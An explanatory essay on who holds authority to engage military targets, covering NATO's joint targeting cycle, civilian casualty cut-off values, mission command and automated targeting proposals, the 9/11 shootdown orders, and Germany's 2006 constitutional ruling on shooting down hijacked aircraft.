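# Who decides to engage a target: command levels, rules of engagement and AI-assisted targeting in homeland defence, low-intensity operations and high-intensity war

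## What is the decision to engage, and who can hold it?

Engagement authority is the power to order or approve the use of a weapon against a particular target. Armed forces decide who holds it before operations begin. A head of government may hold it for one kind of target, and a general, a battalion commander or the crew of a single vehicle for another. Soldiers call these levels of the chain of command echelons. A commander delegates engagement authority by passing it to a lower echelon, and withholds it by keeping the decision or sending it to a higher one.

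Software now proposes targets and some weapons can find their own, which has drawn public attention to who decides to attack. In military practice that decision is made in stages, though much of the debate about keeping a human "in the loop" assumes it happens at a single moment. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that militaries select targets over several phases of a long process, often before anyone has chosen a weapon. The argument draws on targeting courses, exercises and conversations with more than fifty practitioners.

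Two public documents lay out most of that process. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) is the alliance's guidance for commanders and their staffs. Tollast, Sylvia and Savill (2026) describe British practice in *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, using doctrine and interviews. They work at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, and four technology and defence firms supported the project. Doctrine describes intended practice, and governments seldom publish the thresholds they set for a particular war. The British Ministry of Defence redacted parts of its targeting policy, JSP 900, before releasing it, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) upheld the redactions in its decision notice *Ministry of Defence* (2023).

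### Following one target

In a hypothetical case, a NATO force is at war with a state that has truck-mounted ballistic missiles, and one launcher is hidden near a village.

The first decisions come months earlier and don't concern a particular launcher. The North Atlantic Council, which represents the member states, sets the operation's aims and approves its rules of engagement and its "target sets", broad categories such as missiles, air defences or electric power. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who heads the alliance's military operations, proposes the sets, and a committee of senior military representatives endorses them before they reach the Council. The Council also authorises a level of collateral damage. SACEUR may hold back part of this allowance and passes the rest to the commander of the joint task force, who runs the campaign. By this point the member states have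 agreed that their forces may attack missiles.

Intelligence staff then build a folder describing what the launchers are, where they operate and what they do for the enemy. Operations staff check the result against the commander's aims, the law, the rules of engagement and the reliability of the sources. A validation board places the target on a list, and the task force commander approves a shorter, prioritised list. NATO treats this second list as a formal order to the air, land and naval headquarters to engage the targets on it. The village clinic goes on a separate list of places that the force must not strike unless they lose their protection.

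A truck-mounted launcher can move, so the staff plan the attack and wait until the launcher is spotted. Because it may be visible only for minutes, the commander designates loaded launchers as time-sensitive targets and approves a matrix that names who may authorise a strike on each type of target. In NATO's sample matrix, the task force commander may authorise strikes on a loaded Scud launcher, a component commander (the air component's, for instance) on a dangerous surface-to-air missile, and SACEUR on the enemy's political leaders. The sample is illustrative and not a guide to any real operation. It also lists the rules of engagement by number, such as 231, without their wording.

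A drone films a long vehicle under trees, 300 metres from the nearest house. Before anyone can approve a strike, analysts need positive identification, which NATO defines as reasonable certainty that the thing observed is a valid military objective. They must establish the vehicle's function (whether it is a loaded launcher, a fuel truck or a decoy) and confirm that it is where the coordinates place it. The task force commander sets the minimum evidence, and a target close to houses may need several sensors. Tollast and colleagues explain that an enemy can broadcast false radio and radar signals, so a signal alone will rarely justify a strike outside uninhabited areas. The drone stays overhead to maintain the identification and to learn when villagers use the road.

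Meanwhile other analysts prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm that the strike might do to civilians and their property. NATO has no method of its own and normally uses the American one. Certified analysts model the weapon, how it arrives and the time of day, and vary each to reduce the expected harm. If the estimate still exceeds the task force commander's limit, the case must go to a higher authority. If it is within the limit, the commander must still judge whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage of destroying this launcher. NATO says the method supports the commander's judgement but doesn't replace it.

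A military lawyer will have been advising since the launcher was first added to a target folder, and does so again at this stage. The lawyer can warn that the strike would be unlawful, but the commander remains responsible for targeting.

The next step is approval, which most people think of as "the decision". In this case the task force commander gives it on NATO's behalf. But the aircraft overhead belongs to a member state, which may have its own official in the headquarters who approves or refuses the use of its forces. The commander and that official can therefore each stop this mission, though if the official refuses, the staff can still look for another country's aircraft to strike the launcher.

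The crew releases the weapon and has its own decision to make, because the law requires an attacker to call off or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive. If a school bus stops beside the trees, the crew can no longer rely on the approval the commander gave ten minutes earlier. When aircraft support ground troops, the ground commander can delegate authority for a specific engagement to a forward air controller, a specialist who directs the aircraft and clears the crew to release. The ground commander remains responsible for the weapons used.

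Afterwards analysts study the damage and report whether the launcher is out of action and whom else the strike hurt. They may recommend a second strike, and the staff go round again. NATO calls the whole sequence the joint targeting cycle and divides it into six phases:

1. the commander's intent, objectives and guidance
2. target development
3. analysis of the available capabilities
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces
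5. mission planning and execution
6. assessment

On paper the phases follow one another. Ekelhof found that in practice they overlap and run in both directions.

The decision to engage the launcher was split among several groups. The member states decided on a class of targets, and the board decided that this kind of launcher belonged to it. The analysts judged that the object under the trees was a launcher, the commander judged that destroying it was worth the risk to the village, and the crew judged that nothing had changed. Most of this work happens well away from the person who gives the final approval. Ekelhof roughly estimates that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of targeting. If that is close to right, an approving officer mostly accepts or rejects an assessment that other people have put together.

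### Authority, rules, law and self-defence

NATO uses the term "target engagement authority" for the power granted to a commander to approve an engagement. The holder may delegate it to a lower level where the operation plan allows, and an annex to that plan lists the holders. Engagement authority is distinct from rules of engagement, which are orders about when, where, against whom and how a force may use its weapons. A battery commander may have a target in range that the rules allow but still need a general's approval. The general is bound by the same rules and cannot approve a strike outside them without asking for the rules to change.

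Both are subject to the law of armed conflict, also known as international humanitarian law. It requires attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, to refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive, and to take feasible precautions. Governments often permit their forces less than the law does, for political or diplomatic reasons, but they can't permit more. NATO states the same limit for targeting guidance. A superior's approval doesn't make an unlawful strike lawful, and a later section covers who is responsible for such a strike.

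British forces divide the same matter among several documents. As Tollast and colleagues describe it, a Targeting and Effects Directive defines the permitted targets and who can take which decisions, while the rules of engagement set the circumstances in which forces may act. Further guidance covers the point in planning at which someone may approve an operation that puts civilians at risk. The staff must quantify and reduce that risk, and then someone with the authority to accept it must do so. For some very sensitive targets, that person is a minister or senior official, who cannot delegate the decision.

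A patrol that comes under fire from the village may shoot back in self-defence without consulting a matrix. NATO accepts that individuals may use necessary and proportionate force, including deadly force, against an actual or imminent attack, and its targeting procedures do not limit that right. Soldiers may even fire at a building on the no-strike list if someone is shooting at them from it, provided they respect the legal protections that still apply. The details depend on national law and policy, and the allies don't fully agree on how self-defence relates to the law of armed conflict. Belgium entered a formal reservation to the doctrine because a diagram seemed to place self-defence partly outside that law, which in the Belgian view continues to apply.

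The self-defence exception matters because its limits are unclear. An "imminent" threat can mean a man raising a rifle, but a government that reads the word broadly can treat many more engagements as self-defence, with fewer approvals.

### How much time there is to decide

The launcher passed through many hands because there was time for it. NATO sorts engagements largely by how much preparation they allow.

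Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the staff know exist and have validated. The staff schedule the strike for a set time or, as with the launcher, keep a plan ready on call. According to Tollast and colleagues, preparation often takes days or weeks, and large, sensitive or complex targets tend to be handled this way.

Dynamic targeting deals with targets found during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period. These may be known targets that nobody had been able to locate, or unexpected ones that meet the commander's criteria. Staff do the same checks in less time. They find the target, fix its position, track it, choose a weapon and obtain final approval, engage, and assess the result. Deliberate and dynamic targeting can be combined. The planning for the launcher was deliberate and its execution dynamic, which NATO regards as normal for an on-call target.

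Combat engagement is for situations too immediate for either. Suppose a tank company rounds a bend and meets the launcher's escort vehicles, whose crews haven't seen it yet. Nobody has attacked the company, so this isn't necessarily self-defence, and there is no time to convene a targeting board. The company commander attacks under the rules of engagement already in force. Tollast and colleagues similarly describe British practice as action on a mostly tactical basis under normal rules of engagement. Targeting boards don't review these fights in advance, and in a large ground war much of the shooting would be like this. Anyone who studies only the formal cycle will therefore overestimate how much of a war senior officers approve target by target.

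### Three kinds of mission

The same armed force can distribute authority quite differently depending on its mission. The following sections return to three kinds of mission.

Homeland defence is the use of force over or inside a state's own territory, usually in peacetime and among its own population. The standard example is an airliner that stops answering its radio and turns towards a city. Engagements are extremely rare, and a mistake kills people the armed forces exist to protect.

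Low-intensity operations, such as counter-terrorism and counterinsurgency, involve few strikes and close political attention. Tollast and colleagues describe a pace of perhaps one planned operation every few weeks and dynamic strikes several times a day.

High-intensity war is sustained large-scale combat, usually between states, in which there can be hundreds of targets a day. Tollast and colleagues cite reports that the United States and Israel carried out nearly 900 strikes in the first twelve hours of their campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and then hundreds a day for five weeks.

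Real campaigns don't fit neatly into these categories. Hamas and Hezbollah are non-state armed groups, yet Tollast and colleagues place Israel's operations in Gaza and Lebanon in the same trend of scale and tempo as the wars in Ukraine and Iran. Ukraine is defending its own cities while fighting a high-intensity war, so an air-defence crew near Kyiv may have to fire interceptors over civilian homes during a mass attack. The categories also don't determine what the law allows, because under NATO's doctrine the kinds of targeting available depend on whether a situation legally counts as an armed conflict, whatever a government calls the mission.

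### Which human is in the loop?

People usually describe human control of automated weapons with two phrases. With a human in the loop, the system can't engage until a person acts, for instance by confirming the target. With a human on the loop, the system can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

Both phrases describe a relation between a machine and a person. In the launcher example, that person could be the analyst who confirmed the identification, the task force commander who approved the strike, or the crew that released the weapon. These people have different information and different powers. The analyst knows the imagery but can't approve anything. The commander can approve or refuse the strike, but may have looked at a summary for only two minutes. A technician who presses "confirm" on a target that software has nominated is also a human in the loop, even without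 the authority to refuse the target or any means of checking it. A supervisor on the loop may be able to halt a weapon without having had any say in the rules it follows.

International debate has not cleared this up. Most states accept, as Ekelhof observes, that autonomous weapons need some human control, but they disagree over whether it should apply to the weapon, its critical functions or each individual attack. The phrase used in British policy is "context-appropriate human involvement", so who is involved depends on the context. In March 2026, the Ministry of Defence's targeting organisation showed industry slides that listed a blunter principle, "automation by default, human by exception". Tollast and colleagues, who report the slides, also found that practitioners often lacked a shared understanding of how their roles would change.

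They sketch one possible future in which a drone investigates an object that a satellite has detected and sends the coordinates straight to an artillery unit, with no human involved in the chain. People still decided to send the drone to that area, what it should report as a target, and that the artillery could fire on its reports. They may have made those decisions days earlier, at different echelons, and perhaps none of them knew about the village.

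## What determines which echelon holds the authority?

In the launcher example, the task force commander could approve the strike because the expected harm to the village was within a set limit. If the estimate had been higher, the decision would have gone to someone more senior. Commanders and governments set many such conditions in advance. Most concern either how much damage a mistake could do or how long it would take to decide correctly.

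### What moves a decision up or down

Referring a decision upwards takes time, so it needs to bring some benefit. The Cipher Brief, a US national security news site, quotes two benefits from a Department of Defense manual. Senior commanders probably understand the wider campaign better, so they can better judge what a strike is worth. They also control more resources for protecting civilians, such as a second drone to watch the road.

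Both gains are small when the target is a single howitzer in an empty field, and larger when a strike could kill civilians or embarrass a government. This is why ministers keep the decision on some very sensitive targets, and why NATO's sample matrix places the decision to strike the enemy's political leaders at the top of the chain of command.

A target's location can also move the decision to a higher echelon, even where nobody expects casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), a US instruction since replaced by a newer version, treats a target as "sensitive" if the weapon's effects would cross an international border. Sensitive targets normally need approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President. A strike that might breach a canal built above the surrounding land can also need such approval, because the water could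 flood that land.

The choice of weapon also affects who holds the authority. The Joint Chiefs require no formal collateral damage estimate for tank guns and most other direct-fire weapons, because the danger comes more from where the rounds land than from the blast. A tank crew may therefore fire at a building that an aircrew could not bomb without an estimate, though the law of armed conflict applies to both.

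Short-lived targets push authority down to lower commands. In the war against Islamic State (ISIS), the Pentagon gave the general running the campaign more authority to approve strikes that put civilians at risk. US Central Command, the regional headquarters above him, had previously held that authority. Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016) points out that fleeting targets can escape while a commander waits for approval from a higher headquarters. Large numbers of targets also push authority down, because a senior officer can review only so many in a day.

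Communications can move authority up or down the chain of command. A unit that loses contact with headquarters must decide for itself or hold its fire. Good communications let headquarters watch an engagement, and people who can watch tend to want a say in the decision. Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that before armed drones the judgement about civilian harm mostly belonged to the commander on the spot, and sometimes to a pilot or tank crew. Drone video then brought in other people, especially lawyers.

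Gersten ran the drone operations cell on 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when a drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car. By his account, the air commander wanted to strike, but a lawyer at Central Command's headquarters in Florida said the four people nearby were civilians. Gersten replied that they were bodyguards, and the lawyer told him he couldn't prove it. Omar drove away and the drone crew lost him. This is one participant's story, and he plainly thinks the refusal was a mistake, but the lawyer may have been right about the evidence.

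### A casualty threshold as a rule about who decides

Gersten says Central Command responded by setting a number beforehand, so that nobody had to argue about it while a target was getting into a car. US forces later called this number the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. The Joint Chiefs defined it as a rule about who could approve a strike, not as the number of civilians the military was willing to harm. If estimated civilian casualties were at or below the cut-off, the commander could approve the strike. If they were above it, the decision went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated it. A cut-off of zero therefore still allowed strikes that might hurt civilians, but the local commander could not approve them alone.

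Analysts reach the estimate in up to five steps. They begin by drawing a hazard area around the target. If it contains no civilians, civilian buildings or other special hazards, the risk is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise they try a more restricted attack, perhaps with a different warhead or a delayed fuse that buries the bomb before it explodes. They count people only at the fifth step, for each building that remains inside the area:

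Expected casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25. For people indoors it is usually 0.25 if the building lies only in the outer half of the hazard radius.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bomb would affect 4,000 square feet of housing in that outer half. Two people per 1,000 square feet are at home by day and five by night. The estimate is 4 × 2 × 0.25 = 2 casualties by day and 4 × 5 × 0.25 = 5 by night. With a cut-off of three, the commander may approve the strike, but the analysts must mark it "day attack only". A night attack with the same bomb would need approval from Washington. If a heavier bomb put the same floor area in the inner half of its radius, the estimates would rise to 8 and 20, and the commander would need higher approval by day or night.

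Commanders can thus often keep the decision by waiting or using a smaller bomb, which gives them a reason to take precautions. The same incentive could tempt a hurried staff to choose the lower of two defensible estimates. The method leaves some room for this because analysts may base their figures on either the nearest building or the weakest one, and the results can differ. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to tell the commander which assumptions they used.

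As with the launcher, a low estimate does not settle whether a strike is lawful. The estimate also leaves out passers-by and passing cars unless analysts have precise data on them, and it assumes that the weapon works. When time is short, a forward observer or aircrew may make a rough estimate in the field. The Joint Chiefs call this a "degraded mode" that carries more risk. According to a footnote in their instruction, most collateral damage incidents come from misidentifying the target. No casualty formula can catch that error, because analysts apply it to the area around a target they have already misidentified.

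The number also varied within a single war. Officials described a sliding scale to Military Times, based on the target's value and location. A later section gives the figures for Iraq and Syria.

The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. The instruction now in force is classified, so outsiders can't see what replaced them. Some specialists wanted the cut-offs back. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch said that having a number makes people discuss which casualties are acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, said that lower cut-offs coincided with fewer civilian casualties, though the article gives no data to support this.

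Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who advises the Dutch group PAX, said that the military doesn't check its casualty estimates against the number of people who actually die, so nobody knows how accurate they are. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, objects to the practice itself because it is part of a trend of turning complex legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds.

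Gersten's experience suggests that referral can become a formality. As a deputy commander in the campaign against ISIS, he sometimes telephoned General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, at night for permission to exceed the cut-off. He says Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. If that was typical, the cut-off led to the conversation that Holewinski wants, but the senior commander added little judgement of his own.

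### Mission command

Armed forces also delegate through mission command, a general style of command in which a commander explains what a force must achieve and why, sets limits, and lets subordinates decide how to do it. A brigade might be ordered to stop missile launches from a valley until Friday and to leave the bridge standing because the rest of the force needs to cross it. If the brigade loses its radio link and a launcher parks on the bridge, the brigade commander knows to wait until the launcher moves off before attacking it.

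The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports that General Charles Brown, as head of the US Air Force, wanted decisions made at "the lowest competent, capable level". But according to Air Force Times' *Airmen need more trust, autonomy to win next wars* (2023), the Air Force also warned that subordinates may not act outside their commander's legal authorities or ignore the commander's intent. If the general above a brigade can't approve strikes on a power station, the brigade commander can't either, even if the strike would fit the plan.

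Someone therefore still has to grant engagement authority, and one way is to grant it in advance with conditions attached. *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower*, a US Air Force university paper, proposes that central commanders specify these conditions and delegate the authority to lower echelons. The Air Force already does this for less dangerous decisions. *Conditions-based authority empowers Airmen* (Blice and Walker, 2025) describes an aircraft maintenance group in Hawaii whose commander wrote down which decisions maintainers could make under which conditions. A similar order for weapons might allow a battery that has been out of contact with headquarters for an hour to attack enemy artillery without asking permission.

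Military writers give two reasons for delegating this way. The first is that headquarters may be unreachable. *Shared Understanding, Distributed Judgment* (2026), a paper from the Mitchell Institute, a US airpower think tank, cites Marine Corps doctrine, which treats degraded communications as normal in war. The paper recommends sharing information as widely as possible while letting subordinates make decisions within the commander's intent.

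The other reason is workload. Kimmelman and Cantrell (2025), in *Macro-Management in the Air Component*, argue that a major war is too large and too fast for detailed central orders, even when communications work. If they're right, better communications won't return most decisions to headquarters.

The US Air Force says it prefers decentralised execution, but its *Mission Command* admits that recent decades "typified centralization at all levels". Brown told his force that mission command takes daily practice in simple situations before a crisis.

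Tollast and colleagues found that British commanders, officials and ministers had grown used to close involvement in sensitive operations, but expect a large war to force commanders to delegate further down than they find comfortable. Political pressure may push decisions back up, because images of a strike's results reach social media at once and the public demands answers from ministers. Brigades are also acquiring weapons that reach much deeper into enemy territory, so a fairly junior commander's decision could have strategic consequences. That is an argument for keeping authority over some targets at a higher level, even when the brigade can hit them.

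### Hart's "command rheostat"

Hart (2025) proposes a "command rheostat" for varying authority in this way. A rheostat is a variable resistor, which can dim a lamp gradually instead of switching it off. Mike Hart, a retired air vice-marshal who was a Royal Air Force intelligence officer for more than thirty years, makes the proposal in *Redesigning NATO's Targeting Enterprise for Peer Conflict*, an article for the journal of the Joint Air Power Competence Centre (JAPCC), a NATO-accredited body.

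Hart would keep control very tight in "grey zone" confrontations, where states act against each other short of open war. Each use of force in these confrontations sends a political signal, and a careless one could start a larger conflict. Once two states are fighting, he would loosen control for some targets only. Senior leaders would still decide on certain strategic targets, because attacking them might bring the enemy closer to using nuclear weapons. Control would be looser for enemy artillery and missile systems, which need an immediate response. Hart thinks this response will have to come faster than people can decide.

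Much of this is familiar, and Hart himself says that control varied in Libya, Iraq and Syria. He adds a looser setting in which software would match a weapon to a target, supply the coordinates and direct the engagement, potentially with no human directly involved. This goes well beyond mission command, which delegates a decision to a more junior person who can still notice that something is wrong. Hart recognises that the system and its data would have to be proven reliable, but he presents no test results. He also does not say who would adjust the rheostat, or how a unit cut off from headquarters would learn that the setting had changed.

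Hart is a senior adviser at Oracle, which supplies the kind of technology he recommends, including large-scale cloud computing. His commercial interest is a reason to want independent evidence for the part of his argument about automation.

### Weighing delay against error

Two simple calculations show why volume and time push authority down. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose a headquarters must approve 300 targets a day and each review takes 20 minutes. The reviews would take 100 hours a day, enough to occupy thirteen people on eight-hour shifts. A general who reviewed all 300 alone in a ten-hour day would have two minutes for each. Hart says NATO struggled to handle 20 to 30 targets a day over Libya in 2011. At 20 minutes each, one person could review that many in about seven to ten hours.

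The other calculation concerns a single mobile target that stays in place for 30 minutes on average. It assumes that the target is equally likely to leave in any minute, however long it has already been there. The time until it leaves then follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that it is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−t/30).

Suppose a local commander takes 10 minutes to approve a strike and a higher headquarters takes 60. Of the strikes that go ahead, 5 per cent of those approved by the local commander are wrongful (they hit something that was not a lawful target), compared with 2 per cent of those approved by the headquarters. Nobody fires if the target has gone, and objects that staff mistake for targets leave at the same rate as real ones.

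| | Local approval | Higher approval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the target is still there | e^(−10/30) = 72% | e^(−60/30) = 14% |
| Successful strikes per 100 attempts | 68.1 | 13.3 |
| Wrongful strikes per 100 attempts | 3.6 | 0.3 |

To compare the two, let *w* be the number of successful strikes that would be needed to outweigh one wrongful strike. The expected value of an attempt is the chance of a successful strike minus *w* times the chance of a wrongful one. Using unrounded figures, local approval is better when:

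0.6807 − 0.0358*w* > 0.1326 − 0.0027*w*

0.5481 > 0.0331*w*

*w* < 16.5, approximately

Local approval therefore gives the better expected result unless one wrongful strike counts for more than about 16.5 successful ones. A government firing over its own capital would almost certainly give a wrongful strike more weight than that, while one bombing a foreign army in open country might not.

Requiring approval from a higher headquarters cuts wrongful strikes by a factor of about 13, but better judgement accounts for a factor of only 2.5. The rest comes from the delay, since most targets leave before anyone can fire. If the headquarters could answer in 20 minutes instead of 60, the break-even weight would fall from 16.5 to about 7. For a target that can't move, such as a building, higher approval would be better at any weight, because the target would still be there after the delay.

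The model omits the option to wait. It counts a missed target as lost, but a launcher may come back, or a drone may follow it to a place with no houses nearby. Waiting can also do more harm than the model includes, if the launcher fires in the meantime.

It also leaves out escalation. Adding up successes and errors makes sense when each strike is a small part of a long campaign, but much less so when a single strike could bring another state into the war or lead to nuclear use, because destroying more launchers would not make up for either outcome.

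The model also depends on the higher headquarters catching errors that the local commander misses. If both rely on the same misread image, the error rate stays at 5 per cent despite the extra 50 minutes. Rank can't make up for missing information either. In March 2017 a US aircraft bombed a building in Mosul, Iraq, to kill two snipers. According to the Pentagon, the bomb set off explosives that ISIS had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. A brigadier general had approved the strike without knowing that the civilians were inside. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for the previous two days. The investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused had he known.

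## Who decides in homeland defence?

The general who approved the Mosul strike didn't know civilians were in the building. A minister deciding whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner knows passengers are on board, but doesn't know what the hijacker intends and may have only minutes to find out.

Governments keep this decision at or near the top. Germany's Aviation Security Act of 2005 allowed only the defence minister, or a cabinet colleague standing in, to give the order to shoot. In the United States, orders to use force normally run from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the relevant military commander, according to *Staff Statement 17* of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001.

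Most of the considerations in the previous section favour a senior decision-maker in homeland defence, and only the shortage of time favours a lower command level. Even a correct decision could kill hundreds of the state's own citizens. Cases are too rare to overload a minister. The relevant information is spread among air traffic controllers, airlines and police, who don't answer to an air-defence commander.

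Waiting can also be the right decision. In January 2003 an armed man seized a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank unless he got a telephone call to the United States. Two fighters and a police helicopter watched him while the police cleared the towers. After about half an hour it became clear that he was confused and acting alone. He got his call and landed without resistance.

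### The order that didn't reach the pilots

On 11 September 2001, NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air-defence command, was responsible for the air defence of the continental United States. All four hijacked aircraft were in its north-eastern sector (NEADS), which could call on two bases with two ready fighters each, as the 9/11 Commission (2004) was told at a public hearing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controlled civil air traffic, so it was the first to learn that an airliner was in trouble.

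Hijackers had already flown three airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon when the fourth, United 93, turned towards Washington.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:34 | News of the hijacking of United 93 reaches FAA headquarters |
| 10:03 | United 93 crashes in Pennsylvania |
| 10:07 | NEADS first hears of the hijacking |
| Shortly after 10:10 | NEADS tells its fighters over Washington that they have no clearance to shoot |
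| 10:10 to 10:15 | Vice President Cheney authorises fighters to engage the aircraft |
| 10:31 | The authorisation reaches NEADS |
| 10:42 | Other fighters begin taking off with permission to shoot at the lead pilot's discretion |

President Bush was travelling, and Cheney was in a shelter under the White House. Both men recalled a telephone call in which the president approved shooting down airliners that refused to divert. The commission's staff found no documentary evidence of that call, though the records were incomplete.

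A military aide then told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles away and asked for authority to engage it. Cheney agreed at once, and agreed again when the aide returned to say it was 60 miles away. The aircraft was United 93, which had already crashed. The Secret Service was following it on a display that showed its projected path instead of its radar return. A White House official suggested checking with the president, and Cheney phoned him at 10:18 and got his confirmation.

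The condition for shooting changed as the order went down the chain. An officer at the White House told the Pentagon's command centre that fighters could engage the inbound aircraft if they could verify that it was hijacked. At 10:31, NEADS received a chat message that allowed them to shoot down "tracks of interest" that did not respond. An airliner with nothing wrong except a broken radio might meet the second condition but not the first.

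The NEADS commander didn't pass the message on because he was unaware of its ramifications, and two of his officers were unsure how the pilots should act on it. A U.S. Department of Defense history says leaders suddenly had to consider a new mission, shooting down an airliner full of Americans. The only order that reached the pilots over Washington was to identify aircraft by type and tail number. Nobody had told them about hijacked airliners, and when their lead pilot saw the Pentagon on fire, he suspected a Russian cruise missile. Yet at 10:39 Cheney told the defense secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that the pilots had their instructions and had already shot down a couple of aircraft.

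Meanwhile, fighters from Andrews Air Force Base were taking off under different orders. A Secret Service agent had relayed instructions from the White House to the general commanding an Air National Guard wing at Andrews. The general translated them as "weapons free", an air-defence order that in this case left the decision to shoot to the lead pilot. The president and vice president later said they hadn't known that these fighters were in the air. By 10:45 the Andrews fighters were over the capital at the same time as another group, whose pilots had no permission to shoot.

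The commission's staff estimated that United 93 would have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23. The authorisation reached NEADS at least eight minutes too late. The staff doubted NORAD officials' claim that they would have shot the aircraft down anyway.

Cheney decided in seconds. The delays came before, as news travelled up through the FAA and the Secret Service, and after, as the order travelled down. If NEADS had already had the authority to engage, its commander wouldn't have needed to wait for Washington, but he would still have learned of United 93's hijacking four minutes after it crashed. FAA headquarters had known about the hijacking for half an hour and never asked for military help.

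A faster chain would also have passed mistakes to the pilots faster. NEADS had launched the fighters against American 11, which the FAA mistakenly reported was heading for Washington when it had already hit the World Trade Center. NEADS also sent fighters after a Delta flight that had not been hijacked. At about 10:30 Cheney authorised the engagement of another supposedly hijacked plane five to ten miles away, which turned out to be a medical helicopter.

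### What the German court decided in 2006

The German Act was an attempt to settle such a case in advance. It allowed the armed forces to respond to an aircraft that threatened to cause a disaster, in a fixed order:

1. Observe the aircraft from the air, warn its pilot and try to redirect it.
2. If that fails, force it off course or make it land, threaten to use force, or fire warning shots.
3. If that also fails, shoot it down, on the defence minister's order.

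The third step, in section 14(3), applied only if the circumstances showed that someone meant to use the aircraft to kill people and shooting was the only way to prevent it. Six people challenged the provision, arguing that as frequent flyers they might one day be on board such an aircraft. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared section 14(3) void on two grounds.

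The first concerned who may deploy the armed forces inside Germany. The constitution lets them help the federal states in a disaster, but the court held that this help could not include military weapons. When an emergency affects several states, the constitution also requires a decision by the whole cabinet. The Act let a single minister decide if the cabinet couldn't meet in time, which lawmakers expected to be the usual case. The judges rejected this, holding that if there was too little time for the cabinet to decide, the state generally couldn't use this constitutional route to shoot down an aircraft. In 2012, the full court relaxed the ban on military weapons for exceptional situations of catastrophic scale.

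The second ground was human dignity. Passengers on a hijacked aircraft cannot escape, and the court reasoned that a state that kills them to save others treats them as objects. It rejected several arguments for doing so:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane. The judges called this idea an "entirely preposterous fiction".
- Even if the passengers will soon die anyway, a short remaining life has the same protection as a long one. Officials can rarely be sure that they will die, either.
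- The passengers do not become part of the weapon because a hijacker uses the aircraft as one.
- The state has a duty to protect people on the ground, but it may only use constitutional means to do it.

The judges also doubted that a minister could know enough to decide. A pilots' association told them that there is a limit to how close interceptors can get to a suspicious aircraft, and that one can usually only guess at the hijackers' aims until the end. A cabin crew union said that messages have to pass from the cabin to the cockpit and then to the ground, while the situation could change within seconds.

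However, the court would have rejected the law even if better information had been available. It reasoned that shooting down innocent passengers violates their dignity even if the hijacker really does intend to hit a stadium. This rules out any break-even calculation like the one in the previous section when innocent passengers are aboard. The court accepted that people in the stadium could die as a result.

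The dignity argument does not cover an aircraft with nobody, or only attackers, on board. The court held that the state does not treat attackers as objects when it shoots down their aircraft, because they can save themselves by turning away or landing. It still struck down all of section 14(3), because parliament lacked the power to pass it.

The ruling still allows a fighter pilot to force an airliner off course or fire warning shots, but a minister cannot lawfully order the pilot to shoot it down with innocent people on board. If a minister gave the order anyway and the pilot obeyed, neither could rely on section 14(3). The court did not rule on their criminal liability in that case. It also limited its reasoning to situations outside war and did not decide whether citizens might owe a greater sacrifice if an attack threatened the existence of the state.

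### Force at home and force in war

In war, soldiers may attack enemy forces without waiting for a threat. Under Germany's peacetime rules, the armed forces act in response to a danger. They must try to end it by milder means, chosen in proportion to the threat.

The two sets of rules also treat bystanders differently. The law of armed conflict allows some civilian deaths, but under the 2006 ruling no military or public advantage justifies deliberately killing the passengers. The judges were less absolute about people on the ground, but they noted evidence that nobody should shoot if debris would certainly harm people in a densely populated area.

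A drone over an airport might belong to a careless hobbyist, a criminal or a foreign army, so it can be hard to tell which rules apply. Reuters' *Germany expands military powers to fight drones* (2026) reports that investigators often can't trace the pilots of drones over Germany, though experts suspect Russia of many of the flights. German law now requires the federal police to tell the armed forces immediately if there are signs that a drone is part of an attack on the country. The peacetime rules apply until someone concludes that the drone is part of such an attack.

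### Drones leave less time

A large balloon that drifts across a country for several days gives a president time to consult, study it and wait until it is over the sea. United 93 would have reached Washington about 40 to 50 minutes after the first report at FAA headquarters. A drone spotted three kilometres from a runway and flying at 20 metres per second reaches it in two and a half minutes. That is too little time to telephone a minister, explain the situation and get an order back to a gunner.

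The decision to shoot is easier to delegate for a drone than for an airliner. A drone has no passengers, so the German court's main objection to shooting does not apply. A wrong decision also does much less harm, though falling debris can still kill someone.

Until 2026, German soldiers helping a state's police could not use weapons against drones, and the defence minister had to consult the interior minister before sending them. The federal government's bill to amend the Aviation Security Act, *Entwurf eines Zweiten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2025), changed both rules. When a state asks for help, the defence ministry now decides alone and need only inform the interior ministry. The bill assigned the decision to the ministry instead of the minister in person so that the minister could delegate it within the ministry. Parliament's lower house passed the bill in February,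 and the upper house let it through on 6 March, according to dpa-AFX's *Reform des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes passiert Bundesrat* (2026).

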